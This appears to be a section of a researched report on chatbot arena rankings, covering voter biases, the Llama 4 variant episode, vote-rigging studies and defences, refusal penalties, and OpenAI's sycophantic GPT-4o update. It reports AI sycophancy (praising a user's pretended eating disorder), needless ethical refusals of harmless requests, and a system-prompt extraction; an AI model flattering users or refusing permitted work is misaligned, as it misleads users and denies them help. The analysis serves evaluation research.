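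Users could also give reasons, and did so for 1,751 votes. They said the winner was more complete in 60.9 per cent of these votes, that it was more accurate in 48.5 per cent and that it had better charts in 31.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5 came first overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol came first among the votes where users cited accuracy.

Sun and colleagues compared these reasons with measurable features of the work, using a formula similar to style control. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of charts was associated with 68 per cent higher odds of winning. The same increase was associated with 58 per cent higher odds for tables and 59 per cent for running time. The number of words made no clear difference once the other features were included. More charts may mean a more thorough analysis as well as a more attractive one, which is the same problem as with length on Compar:IA.

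Three language models then judged 500 of the same pairs. Each agreed with the human vote in 66 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Humans chose the report with more figures 69.7 per cent of the time, while the AI judges chose it 56.7 per cent on average. The judges more often favoured analyses with more tool calls (steps such as running a script) and more generated files, and they stressed checks and statistical support in their explanations.

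In one pair, a user preferred the report with the stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other. Two of them said they chose it because it treated a non-significant result correctly. A medical trial that finds no significant difference between two drugs has not shown that they work equally well, because it may have had too few patients to detect a difference. A report that claims the drugs are equally effective on this basis could lead someone to a bad decision, and the quality of its charts would not reveal the error.

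In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Humans chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5 per cent), while the three judges did so in 67.6 to 78.4 per cent. This comparison favours the judges, however, because they also decided which report was more correct. The sample is also small, so the human figure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25 to 57 per cent. Voters may have been choosing almost at random with respect to correctness, so the result does not show that they preferred wrong answers.

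Replacing the voters with AI judges would change the ranking considerably. The correlation between the human ranking and each judge's ranking was between 0.455 and 0.643. The replacement would also lose information, since only the users know what they wanted from their own data. It would be sensible to use votes to find out whether a report is useful and have statisticians check a sample for errors. An AI judge could help them choose the sample, but someone would first need to test its verdicts against reports with known mistakes.

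### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Voters' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs of models that stayed the same, either dated versions that companies promise not to alter or models whose parameters anyone can download.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It averaged 17.1 per cent over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

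The relative ranking held steady during 2024, when voters cast 92 per cent of these votes. Throughout the year, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, but those months had few votes and few models.

Chen and colleagues checked whether harder questions could explain the trend. The rise was 1.57 points a month after they accounted for the language, topic, difficulty and length of the requests, and 1.30 points on easy English questions alone. It also appeared in the periods between changes to the website. But the data did not include the text of the requests, so they could not compare votes on identical questions.

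A change in who was voting does not explain it either. Among voters who used the site for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The researchers identified voters by internet address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office. The researchers cannot tell whether people became more demanding or better at spotting faults.

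The models on the site improved a great deal. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 per cent against an average one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all battles was 19.4 per cent at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end, so this share alone does not show the improvement.

A company that tracks its users' approval can make the opposite mistake and think that an unchanged model has become worse. Of the 18 unchanged models with the most votes, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly change measured on pairs without the given model, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

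A developer could use the same correction. If the share of "both are bad" votes rises by 6 percentage points in four months for its chatbot and by 5 for a set of unchanged models, only 1 point remains to be explained. This requires keeping the unchanged models in the arena, even after better models have replaced them elsewhere. The uncorrected figure is also worth keeping, because users whose needs have grown are less satisfied even if the model has not become worse.

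## Llama 4 and vote rigging: how an arena ranking can be distorted

A developer can tune a version of its model to a style that arena voters reward. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 tuned this way took second place on LMArena, but Meta had released a different version for download. Some researchers then studied how developers choose among unreleased models in the arena, and others estimated how many false votes an outsider would need to change a ranking.

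### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the Llama 4 models in early April 2025. The version of Maverick in second place was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on 8 April (Willison (2025)), LMArena called it a model customised "to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles for people to inspect, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

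The downloadable version entered the ranking in 32nd place, according to press reports that month. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different versions of the model on different benchmarks to get better results.

Visitors to the site preferred the experimental version's answers, and nobody has suggested that their votes were fake. The ranking misled people because they thought it described a model they could use. The 30-place gap between the two versions gives an idea of how far tuning to voters' tastes can raise a model's rank, although the versions may have differed in other ways too.

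### Twenty-seven private variants

Three weeks later, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. They focused on private variants, unreleased versions of a model that a developer tests in the arena under an alias. To trace these variants to their developers, they collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models which company had made them.

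"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants tested over three months to Meta and 10 to Google, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the separate arena for questions about images. Some of these attributions may be wrong, because models do not always identify themselves correctly. The three months came just before the release of Llama 4, so other companies may have tested as many variants before their own launches.

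Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking, or for its research lab. They disclose this and say they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. LMArena also had an interest, since its reputation depended on the ranking and it now sells evaluations to developers. However, much of the dispute concerns numbers that readers can check without having to trust either side.

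### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1400. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, which is typical after about 1,000 votes, luck will put one copy at, say, 1391 and another at 1408. If the developer publishes the highest score and withdraws the other nine copies, the published score will average about 1415. This is selection bias. It occurs even though each score is unbiased on its own, because the copy with the highest score has usually had good luck.

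The bias grows slowly with the number of copies:

| Identical copies tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Fresh votes reduce the excess because the luck does not carry over to them. If the best copy has 1415 points after 1,000 votes, the next 1,000 votes will on average give a rating of 1400, and the rating from all 2,000 will be about 1407.5. After 9,000 fresh votes, the excess falls to 1.5 points. A rating that uses only votes cast after the developer has made its choice does not have this bias.

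LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. This fits the calculation above. After 3,000 votes the standard error is between 5 and 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies should score about 12 points too high. That matters at the top of the table, where 15 points can separate first place from tenth.

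Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The two figures cannot come from the same simulation, since testing more variants should raise the best score. The first would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. LMArena objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily rather than taking it from arena data. The simulation therefore shows that the gain exists, but it is a poor guide to the gain's size.

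The simulated variants also differ in quality, whereas LMArena's 11 points seem to cover little more than luck. Fresh votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. If one of 27 variants pleases voters because it is chattier, it will keep pleasing them after release. LMArena sees this as a service to developers, because a good benchmark should help them find their best model. That is fair if the variant is better for the people who will use it, but the more variants a developer tries, the more likely it is to find one that suits arena voters in particular.

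#### One model with two scores

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, on the live LMArena site without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the scores give no evidence of a difference. This is correct, since each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But the researchers already knew that the copies were identical. They were arguing that a developer who can enter a model twice and publish only one score can choose the higher one, and so benefit from ordinary noise.

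They also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which had done about equally well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. A 38-point gap is harder to explain by luck alone, so voters probably did prefer one version. If only that version's score had been published, it would have reflected both a real preference and some good luck, and nobody could have told from the score how much each contributed.

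#### What the published score leaves out

LMArena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, which stops developers from simply reporting their highest test result. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because a developer can still release whichever variant scored highest. He asked for a footnote beside each top model stating how many variants the developer tested and how they scored.

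Such a footnote would help readers interpret a rating. If 20 variants scored within a few points of each other, the developer has a strong family of models, but if one scored 40 points above the rest, readers would want to know how it differed.

### Unequal access to battles and data

An arena also gives developers data they can train on. The developers of both models in a battle receive a real user's question, and may later receive the vote as well. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every question the arena sends it. If a third party hosted the model, the developer could ask LMArena for only 20 per cent of the data.

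Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from its share of battles. OpenAI received 20.4 per cent and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight (downloadable) models received a combined 29.7 per cent. Private variants increase a developer's share. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9 per cent with one variant in the arena to 19.4 per cent with three.

LMArena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, saying the share was 40.9 per cent rather than 8.8 per cent. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The lower figure covers only models with a fully open-source licence, a stricter category than open-weight. Together, the two categories make up 38.6 per cent in the researchers' data, close to LMArena's figure.

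LMArena also decides how often each model appears. The highest daily rate for a Google or OpenAI model was 34 per cent of battles, compared with 3.3 per cent for one from the small company Reka. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable. Its rules of May 2025 (LMArena (2025)) gave a new model five times the usual weight in the draw until it had 3,000 votes, and a top-ten model three times. A one-day peak may therefore reflect a launch. Still, a company that launches often and ranks highly gets more data from volunteers, which may help it rank highly again.

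LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four for Cohere, but they leave out the image arena and stop in March. LMArena also pointed out that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But it promised to say explicitly in future that every developer may test several variants, so a small laboratory could well have read the old policy without realising that it could do so.

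#### Training on the arena's questions

Singh and colleagues tested whether the data help by training three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training material came from arena battles. Each version answered the questions in ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from arena users, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows scores on MMLU.

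| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, giving the paper its much-quoted gain of 112 per cent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard, unlike the arena, has a fixed set of questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings correlate at 98.6 per cent with the arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing different companies' models, and it may not hold for a model trained on material so similar to the test. The experiment shows that training on arena data can greatly improve a model's results on arena-style questions judged by an AI, but how many rating points this would add with human voters remains unknown.

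Singh and colleagues read slightly too much into the flat MMLU scores when they take them as a sign that the model had adapted to the arena without improving more generally. MMLU tests factual knowledge by multiple choice, and practice at conversation is unlikely to raise those scores much. A model could have become better at explaining things or writing letters without scoring higher on MMLU.

Some of the arena's questions also repeat, so a developer with one month's questions already has some of the next month's. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9 per cent including close paraphrases.

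### When old models stop appearing

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena's public code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80 per cent of proprietary models and nearly 90 per cent of open ones.

Retiring models from an arena can distort its ranking because the mix of questions changes over time. Russian made up 1 per cent of questions in April 2023 and 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A model with excellent Russian that left the site in 2023 would have a rating based almost entirely on other languages. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of all four.

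Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, took 57,477 real Chatbot Arena votes for 64 models and deleted the most influential model along with all its battles, about 6 per cent of the total. Twenty-eight of the remaining models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Retiring a model should normally change the ranking less, since Arena keeps a retired model's old battles in the calculation.

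### The rules since Llama 4

LMArena changed its rules in May 2025. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also started a public list of retired models and promised to share every vote behind the leaderboard from July.

In September 2025 it replaced the label with a broader one. Any model that a developer has tested anonymously is now labeled "preliminary" after its release until it has enough fresh votes, however many variants the developer tested. The rules no longer include the number of votes required.

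Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules now in force. A model can appear on the leaderboard only if the public can download it or use it through a generally available service. Arena makes an exception for a model that visitors can already chat with on Arena's site, if the developer publicly commits to a full release within two weeks. The developer must also confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one on the site, and Arena removes the score if it differs.

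These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard, or removed it once people discovered the difference. They do much less about private variants. The table compares the rules with the five changes that Singh and colleagues called urgent.

| Request by Singh and colleagues | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all variants, including withdrawn ones | Only the developer receives an unreleased variant's score |
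| Limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time | No stated limit beyond what the system can handle |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No shares set |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

A company could therefore still test 27 variants, release the one that voters liked best and never mention the other 26. Readers can see from the preliminary label that luck may have raised the score, but not how many variants the company tried. Arena may also be sharing less data than before, since it now says that it releases a fraction of it.

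### How many false votes shift a rank

Outsiders can vote in the arena, although they cannot choose which models enter it. To promote one model, a dishonest voter would first have to recognise its answers, because the site hides the names. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, compared 22 models and found that simple software could usually tell from the words alone whether a particular model had written an answer. With well-chosen questions, the software was right more than 95 per cent of the time.

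The researchers then added false votes to an offline copy of the ranking with about 1.7 million real votes. They worked with Chatbot Arena's developers and did not touch the live site. An attacker has to enter far more battles than it votes in, since the model it wants to promote seldom appears:

| Change in rank | False votes | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
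| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

These numbers are so small because the more honest votes a model already has, the more false ones it takes to change its rating. Suppose a model has won half of its 20,000 battles against equally strong opponents. Adding 1,000 false wins raises its share of wins from 50 to 52.4 per cent, which increases its rating by about 17 points under the Bradley-Terry formula.

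*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) shows that an attacker can promote a model even by voting in matchups that don't include it. Every rating depends on all the others, so these votes can help, for example by lowering a close rival. In the paper's simulations, hundreds of false votes were enough to raise a model's rank. In one case, the strategy lifted a small Microsoft model by 15 places, while a similar number of honest votes moved it by only one. Models in the crowded middle of the table are easy to manipulate because a change of a few points can move them many places.

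The study by Oyarhoseini and colleagues found even lower numbers: in their set of 57,477 votes, reversing three votes or adding nine was enough to change the leader. Like the earlier finding that deleting two honest votes could do so, this result depends on the near-tie at the top. These numbers show how fragile that ranking was, but a real attack would be harder because outsiders cannot reverse other people's votes or choose which two models they see. The set is also far smaller than the millions of votes behind today's ranking.

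Readers who pay attention to confidence intervals are harder to fool. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted the changes needed to put one model clearly ahead of another, with no overlap between their intervals. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping their order. Reversing one vote was enough to swap the models ranked 22nd and 23rd, but a clear lead required reversing 12.

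Careless votes can also distort a ranking, even when nobody intends it. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10 per cent of the votes in a dataset with random ones to imitate bored visitors clicking on anything. Two of the three models they examined moved by five places. Random votes like these can change the order of models whose scores are close.

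None of these studies found anyone rigging a ranking. Chatbot Arena told Huang, Nasr and colleagues in early 2025 that it knew of no attempts. Outsiders can hardly check this, because the public data leave out battles with private variants and votes that the company filtered out as suspicious.

### Which defences help

Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge each defence by how much it adds to the cost of an attack. That cost covers the software that recognises the model, the accounts, and individual actions such as entering a question or voting. Without any defences, an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for the software, because one account would be enough and actions would cost almost nothing. Chatbot Arena already had some protection against automated visitors, so a real attack would have cost more.

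Logins and vote limits work well together. If each account could enter only 50 battles, moving a model from fifth to fourth place would take 360 accounts instead of one. Honest visitors would hardly notice either measure, since most have an email address and few want to vote hundreds of times. But having to identify themselves may lead some people to stay away or ask different questions, which would change what the ranking measures.

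Refusing to count repeated questions is potentially a stronger defence. An attacker who has studied how each model answers one question can reuse that question, but each new one requires preparing the software again, at an estimated cost of $2.20. The 18,000 battles in the example would then cost about $40,000. The rule would not stop someone who can recognise a model by other means, which developers can do most easily with their own models.

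Arena uses a milder version of this defence. Since July 2025 it has limited how many votes it keeps on the most frequent questions, which removes about 10 per cent of all votes. A second filter removes conversations where the visitor tried to make a model reveal its name, less than 4 per cent of the total. These filters also protect the ranking from innocent habits, such as thousands of visitors asking how many r's are in "strawberry".

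A third approach is to look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. In experiments by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, this caught attackers who promoted one model and voted at random in all other battles. It failed when the attackers voted according to the public ranking in those other battles, because they then looked like ordinary visitors. The researchers could catch them again by publishing slightly altered ratings and checking whose votes followed the alterations. But alterations large enough to work well also changed the order of the models, so honest readers would get a less accurate leaderboard.

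Zhao and colleagues expect careless voters to be easier to spot than careless votes. A single odd vote may be a considered choice between two equally good answers, while someone who disagrees with everyone else across 50 battles probably isn't reading the answers. They also suggest asking voters to explain their choices. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It has not published how many votes this affects, and a strict filter could also remove votes from people with uncommon but sincere tastes.

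Min and colleagues tested several such defences and found that filtering reduced the effect of false votes but did not eliminate it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues similarly concluded that defences would not fully stop attackers with plenty of money, who could pay many real people to vote.

The problem is harder to solve in image arenas. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) generated more than 150,000 pictures with 19 models. Their software identified which model had made a picture 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for guessing, even though they had not chosen the requests. When the task was only to tell whether one particular model had made the picture, the software was right about 99 per cent of the time. A distinctive style is part of an image model's appeal, so developers are unlikely to remove it to keep the model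 anonymous.

Since no filter catches everything, an arena can also be more careful about what it announces. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that operators use the same calculations as an attacker to find how many votes a result depends on. If a new leader's place depends on nine votes, the operators could collect more battles between the top two models before updating the table.

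## Refusals and the GPT-4o update: what user approval says about safety

An honest arena vote shows which answer someone preferred, which is not always the safer one. Researchers have studied this mostly through refusals, which may protect others but leave the user without help, and flattery, which may do harm even when it pleases the user.

### How refusals fare in Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, looked for refusals in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, the same set in which deleting two votes could change the leader. Pasch kept only the 49,938 battles in which the visitor asked one question, so that each vote concerned a single pair of answers.

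Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", then labelled 3,500 answers by hand. In an ethical refusal, the model declines a request as illegal, harmful or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, it lacks the information or ability to answer, for example when someone asks for the current gold price. An answer that expressed a reservation but still attempted the task counted as a disclaimer. Pasch then trained RoBERTa on these labels to sort all the answers. It correctly sorted 88 per cent of the labelled answers set aside for testing.

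| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Length does not explain why refusals lose more often, although refusals are usually short and arena voters tend to like longer answers. After Pasch accounted for length and for which models were competing, an ethical refusal was still 37 percentage points less likely to win than an ordinary answer, and a technical refusal was 21 points less likely. Pasch suggests that people accept a technical refusal as a limitation of the software but take an ethical one as a judgement on themselves. That is plausible, but the voters did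 not give their reasons.

If ties count as half a win, an ordinary answer scores 51.5 per cent on average and an ethical refusal 28.5. If a model began refusing 5 per cent of requests on ethical grounds instead of giving ordinary answers, its average score would fall by a little over 1 percentage point, or about 8 rating points. Near the top of the table, that could drop it several places. A developer that wants a high rank therefore has a reason to make its model refuse less.

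### When voters are right to dislike a refusal

Refusing less is sometimes an improvement. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The tool found nothing to flag in 70 per cent of the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds. These included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusing to help someone cheat in a video game protects hardly anyone, so a vote against such a refusal is useful information about quality.

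Voters made some allowance when a model had a good reason to refuse. When the tool had flagged the request, ethical refusals won 11 per cent of battles and lost 43 per cent, compared with 7 and 55 per cent for other requests. For requests about illegal activity, they won 15 per cent and lost 34 per cent, so they still lost more than twice as often as they won. The rest were ties, probably including some battles in which both models refused.

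When a model refuses a request, the person voting on the refusal is the one who made the request, which makes them a poor judge of whether the model should have refused. In an experiment with 480 participants, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that how a chatbot handled a request explained about 22 per cent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people thought its response was, while the intention behind the request explained almost none.

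In the same experiment, participants reacted worst to flat refusals and much better to partial answers, which gave general information but left out the details someone would need to act on it. In Pasch's data, too, longer ethical refusals did better than shorter ones, and answers with an ethical disclaimer did far better than refusals. These results suggest that a developer can win back some of the lost votes without giving out dangerous instructions.

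In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) measured whether people stay in a conversation after a refusal. A model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one, so Kireyev compared what users did in the two cases, using public chat logs from 15 models. Thirteen samples, each covering one model and one source of conversations, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

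The penalty also fell between versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 points for the March 2023 release to 9.8 for the January 2024 release. Since the votes Pasch analysed come from the same early period, the penalty in today's arena could well be smaller. Users who continue the conversation after a refusal are not necessarily satisfied. In the GPT-3.5 sample, 78 per cent of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated the refused request or pushed it further.

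Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated from LMArena data that the stricter refusal policies of proprietary models allow lower-quality open models to compete for risky requests. Pasch (2025) reports in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* that AI judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than people do. Replacing the voters with AI judges would therefore change the incentive to refuse, but a judge that scored every refusal highly would also encourage pointless ones.

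### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it agreed with users or praised them excessively, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI published two accounts in the following week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the tests.

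OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations.

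Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new thumbs-up signal probably made the model agree with users even more.

The update then did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Its scores on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and their reactions are compared with those of other users. The measures included thumbs-up rates, how much people used the product, and which of two answers they preferred, which is much the same thing that an arena measures. The trial users seemed to like the update.

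OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users rather than ordinary ones, such as someone asking for an opinion on a business plan.

Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before release said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over this impression and released the update because the trial users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

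*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), differs slightly from OpenAI's account, which says that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Four employees told the reporters that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version every day. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company had a warning and gave it less weight than the user approval it had measured.

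### How users exposed it

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT praised the hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing its hidden instructions, including one to "match the user's vibe".

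By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night as a quick fix and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The update had been in general use for about four days in a product with 500 million weekly users.

The A/B test and the complaints gave opposite results partly because a bad answer counts differently in each. In an A/B test, one disturbing conversation slightly lowers an average. If 60 per cent of trial users like the flattery and 5 per cent are alarmed by it, the new version can still score higher. But even when most users are happy, one who is alarmed can post the answer publicly, and others can enter the same question to see whether it happens again.

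Many of the people who complained were also testing the model deliberately. Someone who invents a terrible business plan knows what a sensible answer would be, while a person with a real plan may not realise that the praise is undeserved. This simple form of red teaming was possible because flattery is easy to recognise for someone who isn't hoping it is true.

Public complaints also failed to expose some problems. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. It had already prompted a warning of sorts in March, when delighted users emailed OpenAI's leaders to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases cannot show how much the chatbot contributed,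 but people who believe a flattering model are unlikely to report the flattery as a fault.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have measured the problem before releasing the GPT-4o update.

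### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often models take the user's side and how people respond. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models defended the writer in 51 per cent of them on average.

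In one of the experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot. The researchers set up one version to affirm users' actions and another not to. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality.

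These are ratings and stated intentions, and each participant talked to only one version. In an arena, where voters see two answers side by side, a frank answer might make the flattery in the other more obvious, or it might just look unkind by comparison. The experiment doesn't show which. Arena's finding that very positive answers beat neutral ones suggests that voters like warmth, but an answer can be warm and still correct the user.

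Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software that kept the text private to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's view of reality or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and moral judgements. Severe cases were rare, and fewer than one conversation in a thousand had serious potential to distort the user's view of reality. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects received more thumbs-up than average.

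Votes do partly reflect whether an answer is correct. Jung and colleagues examined LMArena votes from 2025 on maths questions with a definite answer, using two AI models to check the answers. When only one of the two answers was correct, voters chose it 74 per cent of the time. Their mistakes tended to involve complex formulas or precise calculations, such as taxes and discount rates. A ranking based on such votes should give accurate models some advantage.

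### Whether preference and safety rankings agree

A direct test would rank the same models by votes and by separate measures of honesty or safety, then compare the two rankings. Most of the evidence so far is indirect. Jung and colleagues conclude from earlier research that votes only weakly constrain a model's honesty and safety.

Two changes to ChatGPT allow rough comparisons between user approval and safety. Trial users preferred the April update, which was more sycophantic than the version before it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users.

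In both cases, user approval conflicted with safety. But these cases became known because something had gone wrong, so they do not show how often such conflicts occur. Across several hundred models of very different ability, rankings by approval and by safety might agree fairly well, since a more capable model may both please people more and make fewer dangerous mistakes. The conflict matters most between close competitors, where slightly more flattery or a few fewer refusals can determine which model ranks higher.

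### Harms that a voter can and cannot see

A vote is most informative about safety when the harm is visible in the answer, as with an insult or an error in simple arithmetic.

Other harms appear only after the vote. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent personal messages written by Claude and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". They may have thought the drafts were excellent when they sent them. An arena could ask some voters again a month later whether they had followed the advice and how it had turned out. In its first account, OpenAI similarly said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Such follow-up would catch some regrets, but not those of people who still believe the flattery.

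Asking users again later would not help when the harm falls on someone else. A person who wanted instructions for breaking into a computer may be just as pleased with them a month later. If a chatbot tells a user that they do not owe a friend an apology, the friend who never receives one does not vote on the answer. Approval may even rise with the harm, since the answer that most harms the other person can be exactly what the user asked for.

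## Gray Swan Arena: public contests to make AI agents break rules

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests on its website, Gray Swan Arena. Participants try to make a model do something its rules forbid, such as showing one patient another patient's medical records, and the most successful win cash prizes. They are looking for harm to other people, which may never come up in an ordinary arena, where people vote for the better of whatever answers they happen to get.

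### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

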